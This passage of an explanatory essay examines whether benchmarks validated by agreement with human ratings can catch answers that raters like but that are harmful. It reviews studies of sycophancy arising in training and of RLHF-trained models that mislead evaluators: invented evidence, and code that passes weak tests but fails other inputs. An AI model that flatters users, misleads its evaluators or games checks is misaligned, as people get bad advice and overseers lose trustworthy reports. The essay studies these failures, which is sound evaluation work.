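Developers train models on choices like these, and many researchers have concluded that these choices make models sycophantic. The Stanford researchers argue that training has probably already made models more appeasing, because developers optimise for immediate satisfaction and flattery raises it. They add that developers have little commercial reason to resist this, since people return to a model that flatters them.

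Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute this account. They point out that researchers have often repeated it without checking whether the models were already sycophantic before preference training. To check, they used three models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. These models are small by current standards, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

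The first copy of each model, known as the base model, had learned only to continue text. The second had also gone through instruction tuning, in which developers show a model examples of requests with good answers. The third was trained on preference data. Yang and colleagues gave every copy three existing tests of sycophancy. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often it adopts the user's stated views, and the social test measures undue validation in its replies to personal questions. On all three, a higher percentage means more sycophancy.

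| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
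| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Instruction tuning added much more on the social test, between 27 and 35 points. The comparison with the base models is rough because they needed a different form of prompt and sometimes wrote incoherent answers. But the comparison between instruction tuning and preference training does not have that problem, and it gives little support to the view that preferences are the main cause.

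After preference training, the developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 trained their models on tasks where a program can verify the answer. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose by another 11.7 points during that stage (last column). A model can therefore become more sycophantic even when the reward doesn't come from people's opinions of its answers.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the behaviour in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each set of training data produced it. In two of the three model families, preference data and instruction-tuning data produced it about equally strongly. But there was far more instruction-tuning data, and the four sets with the strongest effect were all instruction-tuning data. They call this evidence suggestive because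 it does not prove that the data caused the behaviour.

These results apply only to the data and methods that three developers used. A company that trains a larger model on feedback from its own users might find that preferences matter more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe how training could add sycophancy without a human rater choosing it. They had an automatic judge reward a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with emphasis agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. Values picked at random moved the results in both directions.

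They found a larger effect, without any training, when they placed a profile of the user directly before the question. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on SycoDrift, a set of test prompts they had written for the purpose. Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard-Auto present prompts without a profile, so they would miss this effect even if their judges penalised sycophancy.

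Where the behaviour comes from matters less for a rating-matched benchmark than whether raters penalise it. Preference training did not lower any of the three models' scores on the opinion test, and it lowered two scores on the social test by less than 3 points. Even if the preferences did not create most of the sycophancy in these models, training on them did not remove much of it. A benchmark that rewards the same preferences could also leave it in place.

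### When raters cannot see the fault

People can also approve of wrong answers when they have no wish to hear them and would be paid more for rejecting them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this using two tasks with known correct answers. The models are now old and had about 7 billion parameters, so their exact error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The experiment is still useful because it measured correctness and approval separately, before and after training.

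In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for that choice. The 35 evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct decisions.

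Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model based on people's assessments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human assessments to train a reward model. Because evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests, the researchers instead rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

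| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, assessments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training made all three models more convincing, but hardly more correct. After one version of the training, evaluators of the reading task were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, so the rise there cannot come from harder questions.

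The evaluators' comments and the answers suggest why evaluators approved of bad answers. The trained reading models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and made consistent but untrue arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but failed on other inputs.

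In the programming task, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between their two-test reward and the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators. True correctness, measured by the full set of tests, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts. A benchmark designer who chose between the two-test check and the full set by their agreement with human ratings would therefore pick the two-test check, and the benchmark would pass the same faulty programs that the evaluators passed.

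The conditions of the experiment probably made errors more frequent. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so evaluators couldn't read one properly in three minutes. Visitors to a voting website can take as long as they like, but they aren't paid to be right. One of the reading rewards was based on assessments by people without a time limit, and the model trained with it still became more misleading to evaluators who were in a hurry.

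The programming result warrants more caution, because Wen and colleagues built the reward around a weakness they had already noticed in their evaluators. It shows what happens when a model learns to satisfy a check that is too easy. The result for Chatbot Arena votes is closer to ordinary practice, since developers train on that kind of data.

### What people expected of the model

A rating can also depend on something outside the answer. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's opinion of a model depends on what they have heard about it in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. Each of the 162 participants read a page that named a model and gave scores for its abilities, then used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. The page accurately described the model they would use for a third of participants. The others read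 about a stronger or weaker model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

Participants then used the model for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. They rated the model's usefulness and intelligence before and after the session. At the start, the group that expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, and the group that expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it.

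The description affected how people worked but not the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model they had actually used. In the acronym task, people who believed they had a stronger model submitted acronyms closer to the model's own wording. Their average similarity score was 0.32, where 1 means identical, against 0.17 for people who believed they had a weaker model. The first group may have relied more on the model's suggestions, although they also sent it more messages.

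Morabito and colleagues then asked what predicted the change in each person's impressions over the session. The quality of the finished work did not predict it on either measure (coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11). Whether the model had met the person's expectations did predict it (0.47 and 0.50), as did the change in the person's confidence in working with the model.

The researchers conclude that preference data, including the votes behind public leaderboards, may reflect raters' expectations at least as much as the model's ability. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured general impressions after a session of work, not votes between unnamed models as on Chatbot Arena. A famous name can't influence such a vote unless the voter recognises the model's style. The finding applies more readily to ratings given inside a product, where people know which model they are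 using.

The lack of a link between quality and impressions could also come partly from a poor measure of quality. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores about as well as those raters' scores correlated with each other. If people disagreed widely about what makes an acronym funny, GPT-5 could match that level of agreement and still measure quality badly, and a poor measure rarely predicts anything. Participants, however, reported both their impressions and whether the model had met their expectations, so a generally good or bad mood would have pushed both answers in the same direction.

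## What agreement with ratings can and cannot detect

When raters approve of a harmful answer, a judge can match their rating or flag the answer, but it can't do both. The case against relying on agreement to find such answers has four steps:

1. Designers choose a judge, or call it valid, because its verdicts match the ratings.
2. The rating of an approved but harmful answer is "good".
3. A judge that passes this answer matches the rating, and a judge that flags it does not.
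4. Each approved but harmful answer that a judge catches therefore lowers its agreement, if its other verdicts stay the same.

### A thousand answers

Suppose raters approve 800 of 1,000 answers and reject 200. An independent check finds that 60 of the approved answers and 140 of the rejected ones are harmful. The other rejected answers are sound, but the raters disliked them. Three automatic judges then assess the same answers.

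| Judge | Agreement with ratings | Approved but harmful answers found | Sensitivity (all 200 harmful answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every rating | 100% | 0 of 60 | 70% |
| Copies the ratings, but also flags 45 approved answers that are harmful | 95.5% | 45 of 60 (75%) | 92.5% |
| Copies the ratings, but also flags 45 approved answers that are sound | 95.5% | 0 of 60 | 70% |

The second judge is the best detector, but it agrees with the ratings less than the copying judge does and only as much as a judge that made 45 plain mistakes. The copying judge is still somewhat useful because it flags the 140 harmful answers that the raters rejected. Agreement is good evidence that a judge will catch the faults that raters notice.

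Real judges also make other errors, so the better detector will not always come last. A judge that copied the ratings but got 50 of them wrong would score 95 per cent, slightly below the detector, even though the detector's 45 catches would still count against it.

A gap of 4.5 points is also small compared with how often people disagree. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, two people independently judged whether each of 90 answers broke a particular rule, and they agreed 88.9 per cent of the time. At that rate, two people would differ on about 111 of 1,000 answers, more than twice the 45 on which the detector differs from the ratings. An automatic judge agreed with the human labels 86.7 per cent of the time.

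Finer distinctions produce more disagreement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree with them. Two expert coders classified what happened to the disputed claim, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.54. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. An automatic judge had a kappa of 0.52 with the human labels. The detector in the invented example would have a kappa of 0.87 with the ratings.

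A developer who requires a judge to agree with people as often as people agree with each other would therefore accept both the copying judge and the detector. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) formalizes this kind of comparison by estimating the probability that a judge's labels are at least as close to the other annotators' labels as those of a randomly chosen human annotator. If closeness means plain agreement, a judge that always gives the most common human label gets a perfect score, even if that label is wrong.

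### Rankings hide the error further

Benchmarks usually report an order of models, and one badly misplaced model barely affects the usual measure of agreement between two orders. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Suppose that the fifth-best of 20 models flatters its users so well that raters put it first. It moves four places, and the four better models each drop one place. The sum of the squared differences is 4² + 4 × 1² = 20, so

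ρ = 1 − (6 × 20) / (20 × 399) = 1 − 120/7,980 = 0.985.

The raters' ranking wrongly puts the flattering model first, but its correlation with the true order is still 0.985. If benchmarks are scored by their correlation with the raters' ranking, one that copies that ranking scores 1, while one that ranks the flattering model correctly scores 0.985.

Larger errors can also leave the correlation high. Moving the tenth-best of 20 models to first place gives a correlation of 0.932, the same as that between Arena-Hard-Auto and the Chatbot Arena ranking, also over 20 models. Many different rearrangements could produce that figure, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Arena-Hard-Auto misplaced any model that badly. Moving the worst model to first place would be easier to notice, because the correlation would fall to 0.714.

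Faulty labels can also change which model appears better on tests that have answer keys. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. On one of these, the image recognition test ImageNet, the smaller model ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 once the labels were corrected, if the originally mislabelled pictures became 6 per cent more prevalent. People could correct these labels by looking at the pictures again. A second reading of the reply to the man with the guest list would help only if the new reader applied a different standard.

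### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers usually evaluate a new test by comparing it with the best existing one, which they call the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that they assume the reference is always right, so they count every disagreement as the new test's error. A new test that finds disease the old one missed will therefore seem to produce false positives, as BMJ's *Tarnished gold* (2012) also describes.

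In *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019) simulated a test on 100 people with a disease and 100 without it. Against a perfect reference, the test had a sensitivity of 97.0 per cent and a specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) of 85.0 per cent. When they randomly misclassified 5 per cent of people in the reference, the test's apparent sensitivity fell to 92.9 per cent and its apparent specificity to 79.4 per cent, although the test had not changed. Even a perfect test would be very unlikely to show a sensitivity of 99 per cent against such a reference.

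The distortion can be much worse when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people have a disease and the reference misclassifies 5 per cent of both the sick and the healthy. It will correctly identify 19 of the sick and wrongly label 49 healthy people as ill. A perfect test would agree with only 19 of these 68 positive results, so its apparent sensitivity would be 28 per cent.

These examples assume random errors, which make every good test look worse. McHugh and colleagues distinguish random errors from reference bias, where the reference consistently errs in one direction. Bias is harder to find because several references may agree and all be wrong. They add that in rare cases bias can make a test look better than it is, because the test and the reference misclassify the same patients.

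The simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* compared two tests against an imperfect reference. The estimated difference in sensitivity and specificity between the tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors closely followed those of the reference and the other's did not. The copying judge and the better detector differ in much the same way. Such a difference is rare in medicine but likely in a rating-matched benchmark, because its designers look for a judge that gives the same verdicts as the raters.

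### Which medical remedies carry over

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating a test when a perfect reference is missing or incomplete. Several of the methods could apply to benchmarks, but each needs something the ratings cannot supply.

**Correction formulas** adjust the results for known errors in the reference. In the example of 1,000 answers, the raters rejected 140 of 200 harmful answers and approved 740 of 800 sound ones, so their sensitivity is 0.7 and their specificity is 0.925. A formula from Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, then recovers the true number of harmful answers:

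(1,000 × 0.925 − 800) / (0.7 + 0.925 − 1) = 200.

This total is correct, but it does not identify the 60 harmful answers that the raters approved. Someone would also have to check a sample of answers independently to learn how often the raters err.

Correcting the score of a judge requires a further assumption. According to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, the test and the reference must be conditionally independent, which means that among answers of the same true quality, an error by one must not make an error by the other more likely. The formula for corrected sensitivity is then

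(F × Sp − D) / (H × (Se + Sp − 1)),

where F is the share of answers the judge flags, D is the share it flags although the raters approved, H is the true share of harmful answers, and Se and Sp are the raters' sensitivity and specificity. For the copying judge, this gives (0.2 × 0.925 − 0) / (0.2 × 0.625) = 1.48, a sensitivity of 148 per cent. The detector gets 145 per cent. Both figures are impossible, and the formula still puts the worse judge first.

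**Latent class analysis** estimates an unknown truth from the pattern of agreement between several tests. The simplest version assumes that the tests err independently. More complex versions allow for shared errors, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that versions with different assumptions can fit the same data well and give different estimates.

Language models often share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

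9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli also tried established ways of weighting the votes, including the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rate. These methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap across the tasks he tested. His results show that adding more judges is a poor substitute for independent evidence, but they do not measure how often models share people's approval of harmful answers, because he used human opinion as the standard.

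In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in how they select judges for an AI dental hygiene coach. They use agreement between models to narrow the list of candidates, but leave the question of accuracy to experts, who will grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores. They have not yet done this expert grading.

**Discrepancy analysis** applies a further test only where the new test and the reference disagree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that researchers generally advise against it because it produces biased estimates. In the example, a reviewer would examine the 45 answers the detector flagged and confirm that the detector was right, but would never see the 15 harmful answers that both the detector and the raters passed. The copying judge would produce no disagreements to examine. Some researchers propose also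 checking a sample of cases where the two agree, which would expose some shared errors.

**A fair umpire** is the remedy that carries over most easily from medicine. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, recommend settling disagreements between an old and a new test with a third source of evidence, such as how the patients' illness develops or responds to treatment. The umpire can be imperfect if it is better than chance and favours neither test. It could be a calculation for the woman with the positive result, and for the man with the guest list it could be whether he and his friend later made up, though people can fall out or reconcile for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Such evidence can show that the detector is better than the copying judge, but not how many harmful answers both missed.

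Medicine has no settled procedure for replacing a reference standard. White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies for *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (August 2026) and found only 13 that addressed the question. They call for formal guidance.

### Exceptions to the argument

The argument holds strictly only if each answer has a single label and the designers require the judge to match it. Pleasing but harmful behaviour can still be detected in four situations, though not always through the matched score.

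The designers might keep a record of how raters split. Suppose that five people rate every answer, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a fault. A majority will notice it only 16 per cent of the time, but at least one person will notice it 83 per cent of the time. A benchmark matched to the full set of ratings can reproduce the share of raters who object, and can therefore flag answers that a majority would approve. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that when an item may have several correct ratings, the way researchers collect and combine ratings affects which LLM judge they select.

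Keeping the split among raters means keeping their mistaken objections too. If each of the five raters independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a sound answer, about 41 per cent of sound answers will draw at least one objection. The split also won't reveal a weakness that all the raters share. If all five enjoy being told they were right, none will object to an answer that tells them so.

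A judge might also generalise beyond its labels. If raters reject obvious arithmetic mistakes, a judge trained on their ratings could learn to penalise wrong arithmetic in general, and might then detect the mistake that the same raters missed in the reply about the medical test. A general-purpose language model may be good enough at statistics to do this without any training on ratings. In both cases, the judge detects the mistake only by departing from the ratings. Choosing judges by agreement therefore gives designers no reason to keep this ability, and some reason to discard it.

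If different raters provided the labels, the benchmark would still match human ratings, but it would miss whatever the new raters miss. Raters in Community Alignment, unlike voters in Chatbot Arena, slightly penalised agreement with invalid moral claims, so a judge matched to their choices might do the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions may also matter, because a voter on an open website may choose a personal favourite, while an annotator in a study of values may apply a broader standard.

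Finally, researchers can rescore stored answers by another standard, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with existing preference data. The prompts and answers in a rating-matched benchmark can be valuable for this, but researchers identify the harmful answers by applying the new standard, and the matched score does not help. They can also find only the faults that the stored prompts brought out, which is a serious limit if the designers have removed most requests for personal advice.

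### When training and testing share the same errors

The discussion so far applies to models whose answers are fixed. Training a model on the same kind of ratings can increase the number of harmful answers that raters approve of, because it makes the model produce more of whatever gets high ratings.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formal account of this process. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not, and let r be the answer's score from a reward model. Training raises the average score but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(t·r) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number t measures how strongly training pursues the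 reward. The resulting change in sycophancy for a given prompt is

Cov(A, e^(t·r)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance across the original model's answers and Z is the average of e^(t·r). Sycophancy rises if endorsing the user tends to go with a high reward weight, and falls if correcting the user does.

Suppose a model originally endorses a false belief in 20 per cent of its answers, and every endorsement scores 0.36 higher than every correction, enough to win 59 per cent of comparisons. Training with t = 1 raises that share to 26 per cent, and training with t = 5 raises it to 60 per cent, although the raters' preference is the same in both cases. If the original model never endorsed the belief, this kind of training could not make it start, because there would be no such answers to favour.

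The reward model learns its scores from comparisons, so Shapira and colleagues also ask which preferences produce a gap. For each pair of an endorsing and a correcting answer, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement, ln(P / (1 − P)), and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the preferences, endorsements have a higher average reward if and only if this average is positive. It can be negative even when endorsements win most pairs. For example, if raters prefer the endorsement 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs but only 5 per cent of the time in a tenth, the average is about −0.11, because the strong rejection in one pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine. The average reward determines the direction of change only when training is gentle. Under strong training, a few endorsing answers with very high scores can reverse it.

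The researchers measured how often the gap occurs by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

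The same pressure therefore helped on most of these prompts but did harm on a large minority. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training has mixed effects. The mathematics assumes unlimited preference data and perfect training, so it predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

A rating-matched benchmark can count such harm as progress. Suppose training raises the number of approved answers in the earlier example from 800 to 900, while the number of approved but harmful answers rises from 60 to 150. The copying judge's score rises by 10 percentage points, although the model gives only 10 more answers that are both approved and sound. The judge still agrees perfectly with the raters but now misses 150 harmful answers.

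Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a general risk of reducing many human aims to one score. Answers of very different quality can receive the same score, and training pushes a model towards the bad ones when they are easier to produce. They argue that if developers update the evaluator and the model together, both can develop the same blind spots. The survey uses this hypothesis to organise earlier findings and doesn't establish how often the process happens.

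Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.36 would cancel the advantage and keep the rate of endorsement at 20 per cent. But to apply the penalty, the developer must know which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them, and approval ratings don't provide that information.

An automatic judge can introduce a similar error through its instructions. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues mentioned earlier, a Claude model wrote grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. A second set of rubrics favoured the opposite of each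 value. The researchers trained a separate copy of the small model with each rubric.

By the end of training, the copies that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88 per cent of their answers, and the paired copies that suppressed them did so in 36.93 per cent, a difference of 2.95 points. A copy trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89 per cent, so emphasis added about 2 points and suppression removed about 1. The difference between the paired copies grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500. It reached 5.98 points for supportiveness, one of the values picked as likely to increase inappropriate agreement.

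The final test could measure the increase because it did not reuse the training rubrics. Its grader had separate notes on whether each user's claim was valid. The supportiveness rubric would have given the copies a higher score for validating a user's mistaken view.

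## How the validity of a benchmark is assessed

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the quality, or construct, it is claimed to measure, so the same score can be valid for one claim and not for another. For example, Arena-Hard-Auto closely reproduces the Chatbot Arena ranking, so its scores are good evidence of which models voters prefer, but they may be much weaker evidence of which models give sound advice.

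The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language model benchmarks and distinguishes several forms of validity. This section applies six of them to a rating-matched benchmark meant to measure answer quality.

| Form of validity | Meaning | Likely result for a rating-matched benchmark |
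|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a reasonable measure | Passes, because the prompts are realistic and the winning answers read well |
| Content | The tasks cover all important parts of the construct | Fails if the prompts leave out areas such as personal advice |
| Predictive | Scores forecast later performance | Passes for future votes, but not necessarily for later harm |
| Convergent | Scores correlate with other tests of the same construct | Passes if the other tests also depend on ratings |
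| Discriminant | Scores do not follow things the test is not meant to measure | Fails if pleasantness raises the score of sound and harmful answers alike |
| Criterion | Scores agree with an accepted outside measure | Passes if the ratings are that measure, but may fail against an independent criterion |

### Checks that a benchmark can pass while missing harm

Face validity offers little protection against a benchmark that rewards harmful answers, because the harmful answers that raters approve also look good on inspection. Anyone who checked the benchmark by reading a sample of winning answers could be misled in the same way as the raters.

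A review of content validity could find subjects missing from a benchmark. It would show, for example, that BenchBuilder's filter removes most requests for personal advice. But restoring those requests would not change which qualities the judge scores highly.

Agreement between tests of the same concept, known as convergent validity, can mislead when the tests share a method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks using results from 53 models. It found that whether two benchmarks used an automatic judge was a better predictor of how similar their results were than whether they claimed to measure the same concept. The finding held when a second language model rescored four of the benchmarks. Two benchmarks may therefore agree because similar judges scored them, and a designer who cites that agreement as evidence of validity may be relying on an error the judges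 share.

### Varying harm while holding approval constant

A discriminant check would change how harmful an answer is and keep its pleasantness the same. For the man with the guest list, a designer could write four replies that combine a warm or cold tone with correction or endorsement. Two judges might then give these invented scores out of 10:

| Reply | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, corrects him | 8 | 8 |
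| Warm, endorses him | 8 | 4 |
| Cold, corrects him | 5 | 7 |
| Cold, endorses him | 5 | 3 |

Judge 1 adds three points for warmth and ignores endorsement, while Judge 2 adds one point for warmth and subtracts four for endorsement. If most warm answers in a benchmark were sound, both judges could agree well with the voters, and only a controlled comparison like this one would show the difference between them.

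Tone is only part of what makes an answer pleasant, because the man also enjoys the endorsement. A stricter check would use pairs of answers that raters scored equally but that differ in harm according to an independent criterion. A judge that reproduced the ratings exactly would give both answers the same score and so fail the check.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two similar conditions for a valid automatic judge. The judge's verdict must stay the same after an edit that leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and must change after a small edit that alters that quality. Earlier research has thoroughly documented failures to meet the first condition, such as verdicts that shift with length or formatting.

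The researchers tested seven judges on overclaiming, where a statement covers too many situations (scope) or sounds too certain (strength). At the same level of steadiness under harmless edits, all seven judges were more sensitive to the same one of these two faults, a difference that a test of steadiness alone would have missed.

Chen and colleagues also built simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers. These reproduced between 55 and 67 per cent of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench. Guessing between two answers would match about half. A judge could therefore reach respectable agreement with the labels without assessing what the answers say. This does not mean that most voters judged by appearance, because good answers may also tend to look good.

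### Comparing scores with an outcome

If designers use ratings as the criterion for validity, a benchmark built to match those ratings will automatically pass a check against that criterion. The check becomes informative when the criterion is independent of the ratings. An example from university teaching shows how much the choice of criterion can matter.

Universities typically measure teaching quality by students' evaluations of their professors. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared these evaluations with how well a professor's students did in the course itself and how well they did later in follow-on courses. Students were randomly assigned to professors, so the strongest students could not all choose the professors they liked best. Students who had learned little could not avoid the follow-on courses, which were mandatory.

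Professors who were especially good at raising results in their own course taught in ways that improved their evaluations but harmed their students' results in later, more advanced courses. Results from the first course would have been a poor criterion for checking the evaluations, because they rose along with the evaluations and the harm appeared only later.

A chatbot's advice could likewise seem to solve a problem by the end of a conversation but make it worse over the following month. The teaching study shows that people can give higher ratings to something that serves them worse, even after a whole course with it. It doesn't show how often this happens with chatbots, and later grades are only one aim of teaching.

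The choice of criterion also affects which automatic judge looks best. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 judges on several tests, including MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and JudgeBench, which uses objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from sixteenth to fifth. Part of this movement occurred because the judges were so close on MT-Bench that a tiny difference could move one several places. Their agreement scores spanned only 13.5 percentage points there, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench.

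The paper recommends validating judges on at least two tests, one based on preference and the other on correctness. This would help with questions like the one about the medical test, but not with the one about the guest list, which has no answer key.

### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues examined how designers justify their benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened them down to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 and coded each using a common set of questions about its construct, tasks, scoring and claims. For the 46 papers that two experts reviewed, average agreement beyond chance was only 0.52, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

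Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. This figure is too high, because it includes designers who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. To compare results, 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Arena-Hard-Auto would do well on both counts because it has confidence intervals and a detailed comparison with voters, but neither is evidence about harm.

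About a fifth of the papers did not define what they were measuring, and 47.8 per cent of the definitions given were of contested concepts. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The review makes eight recommendations for designers:

- Define the construct and measure its components separately.
- Control for other abilities that affect the score.
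- Choose prompts that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
- Check whether models may have seen the test during training.
- Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and describe any human raters.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

The most useful recommendation for detecting approved but harmful answers is to measure components separately. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of emotional support that scores each behaviour from 1 to 10. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, while the average over nine behaviours fell by only 0.32. An instruction to listen without trying to solve the problem raised GPT-5's score for that behaviour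 by 3.46 points, but someone who saw only the average would have had little reason to try it.

A designer could follow most of the eight recommendations without comparing scores with an independent outcome. The final part of the checklist comes closest to requiring this comparison, since it says designers should justify the benchmark's relevance using real-world applications. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

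*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) takes a statistical approach to the same problem. Social scientists often use latent factor models to infer hidden abilities from test scores that rise and fall together. With language models, this method tends to produce one dominant factor that mostly reflects size, because larger models do better on almost everything. Similarly, a study that tested schoolchildren of all ages together might find a single "general ability" that mostly reflected age. Computer scientists have a different method, scaling laws, which predicts scores from a language model's size but ignores measurement error.

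Kearns combines the latent factor model and the scaling-law model in what he calls a structured capabilities model. It assumes that a language model's size influences its capabilities, which influence its benchmark scores, and that each score contains some error. He fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of scores. His model gave a simpler explanation of the data than the latent factor model, and was better than the scaling-law model at predicting results on benchmarks unlike those used to fit it.

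The same method might separate a tendency to please from a tendency to harm, but only if some of the benchmarks measured harm independently of ratings. If every score came from ratings, the analysis could divide approval into components such as warmth and clarity without identifying which answers were harmful.

### Whether the ratings are themselves valid

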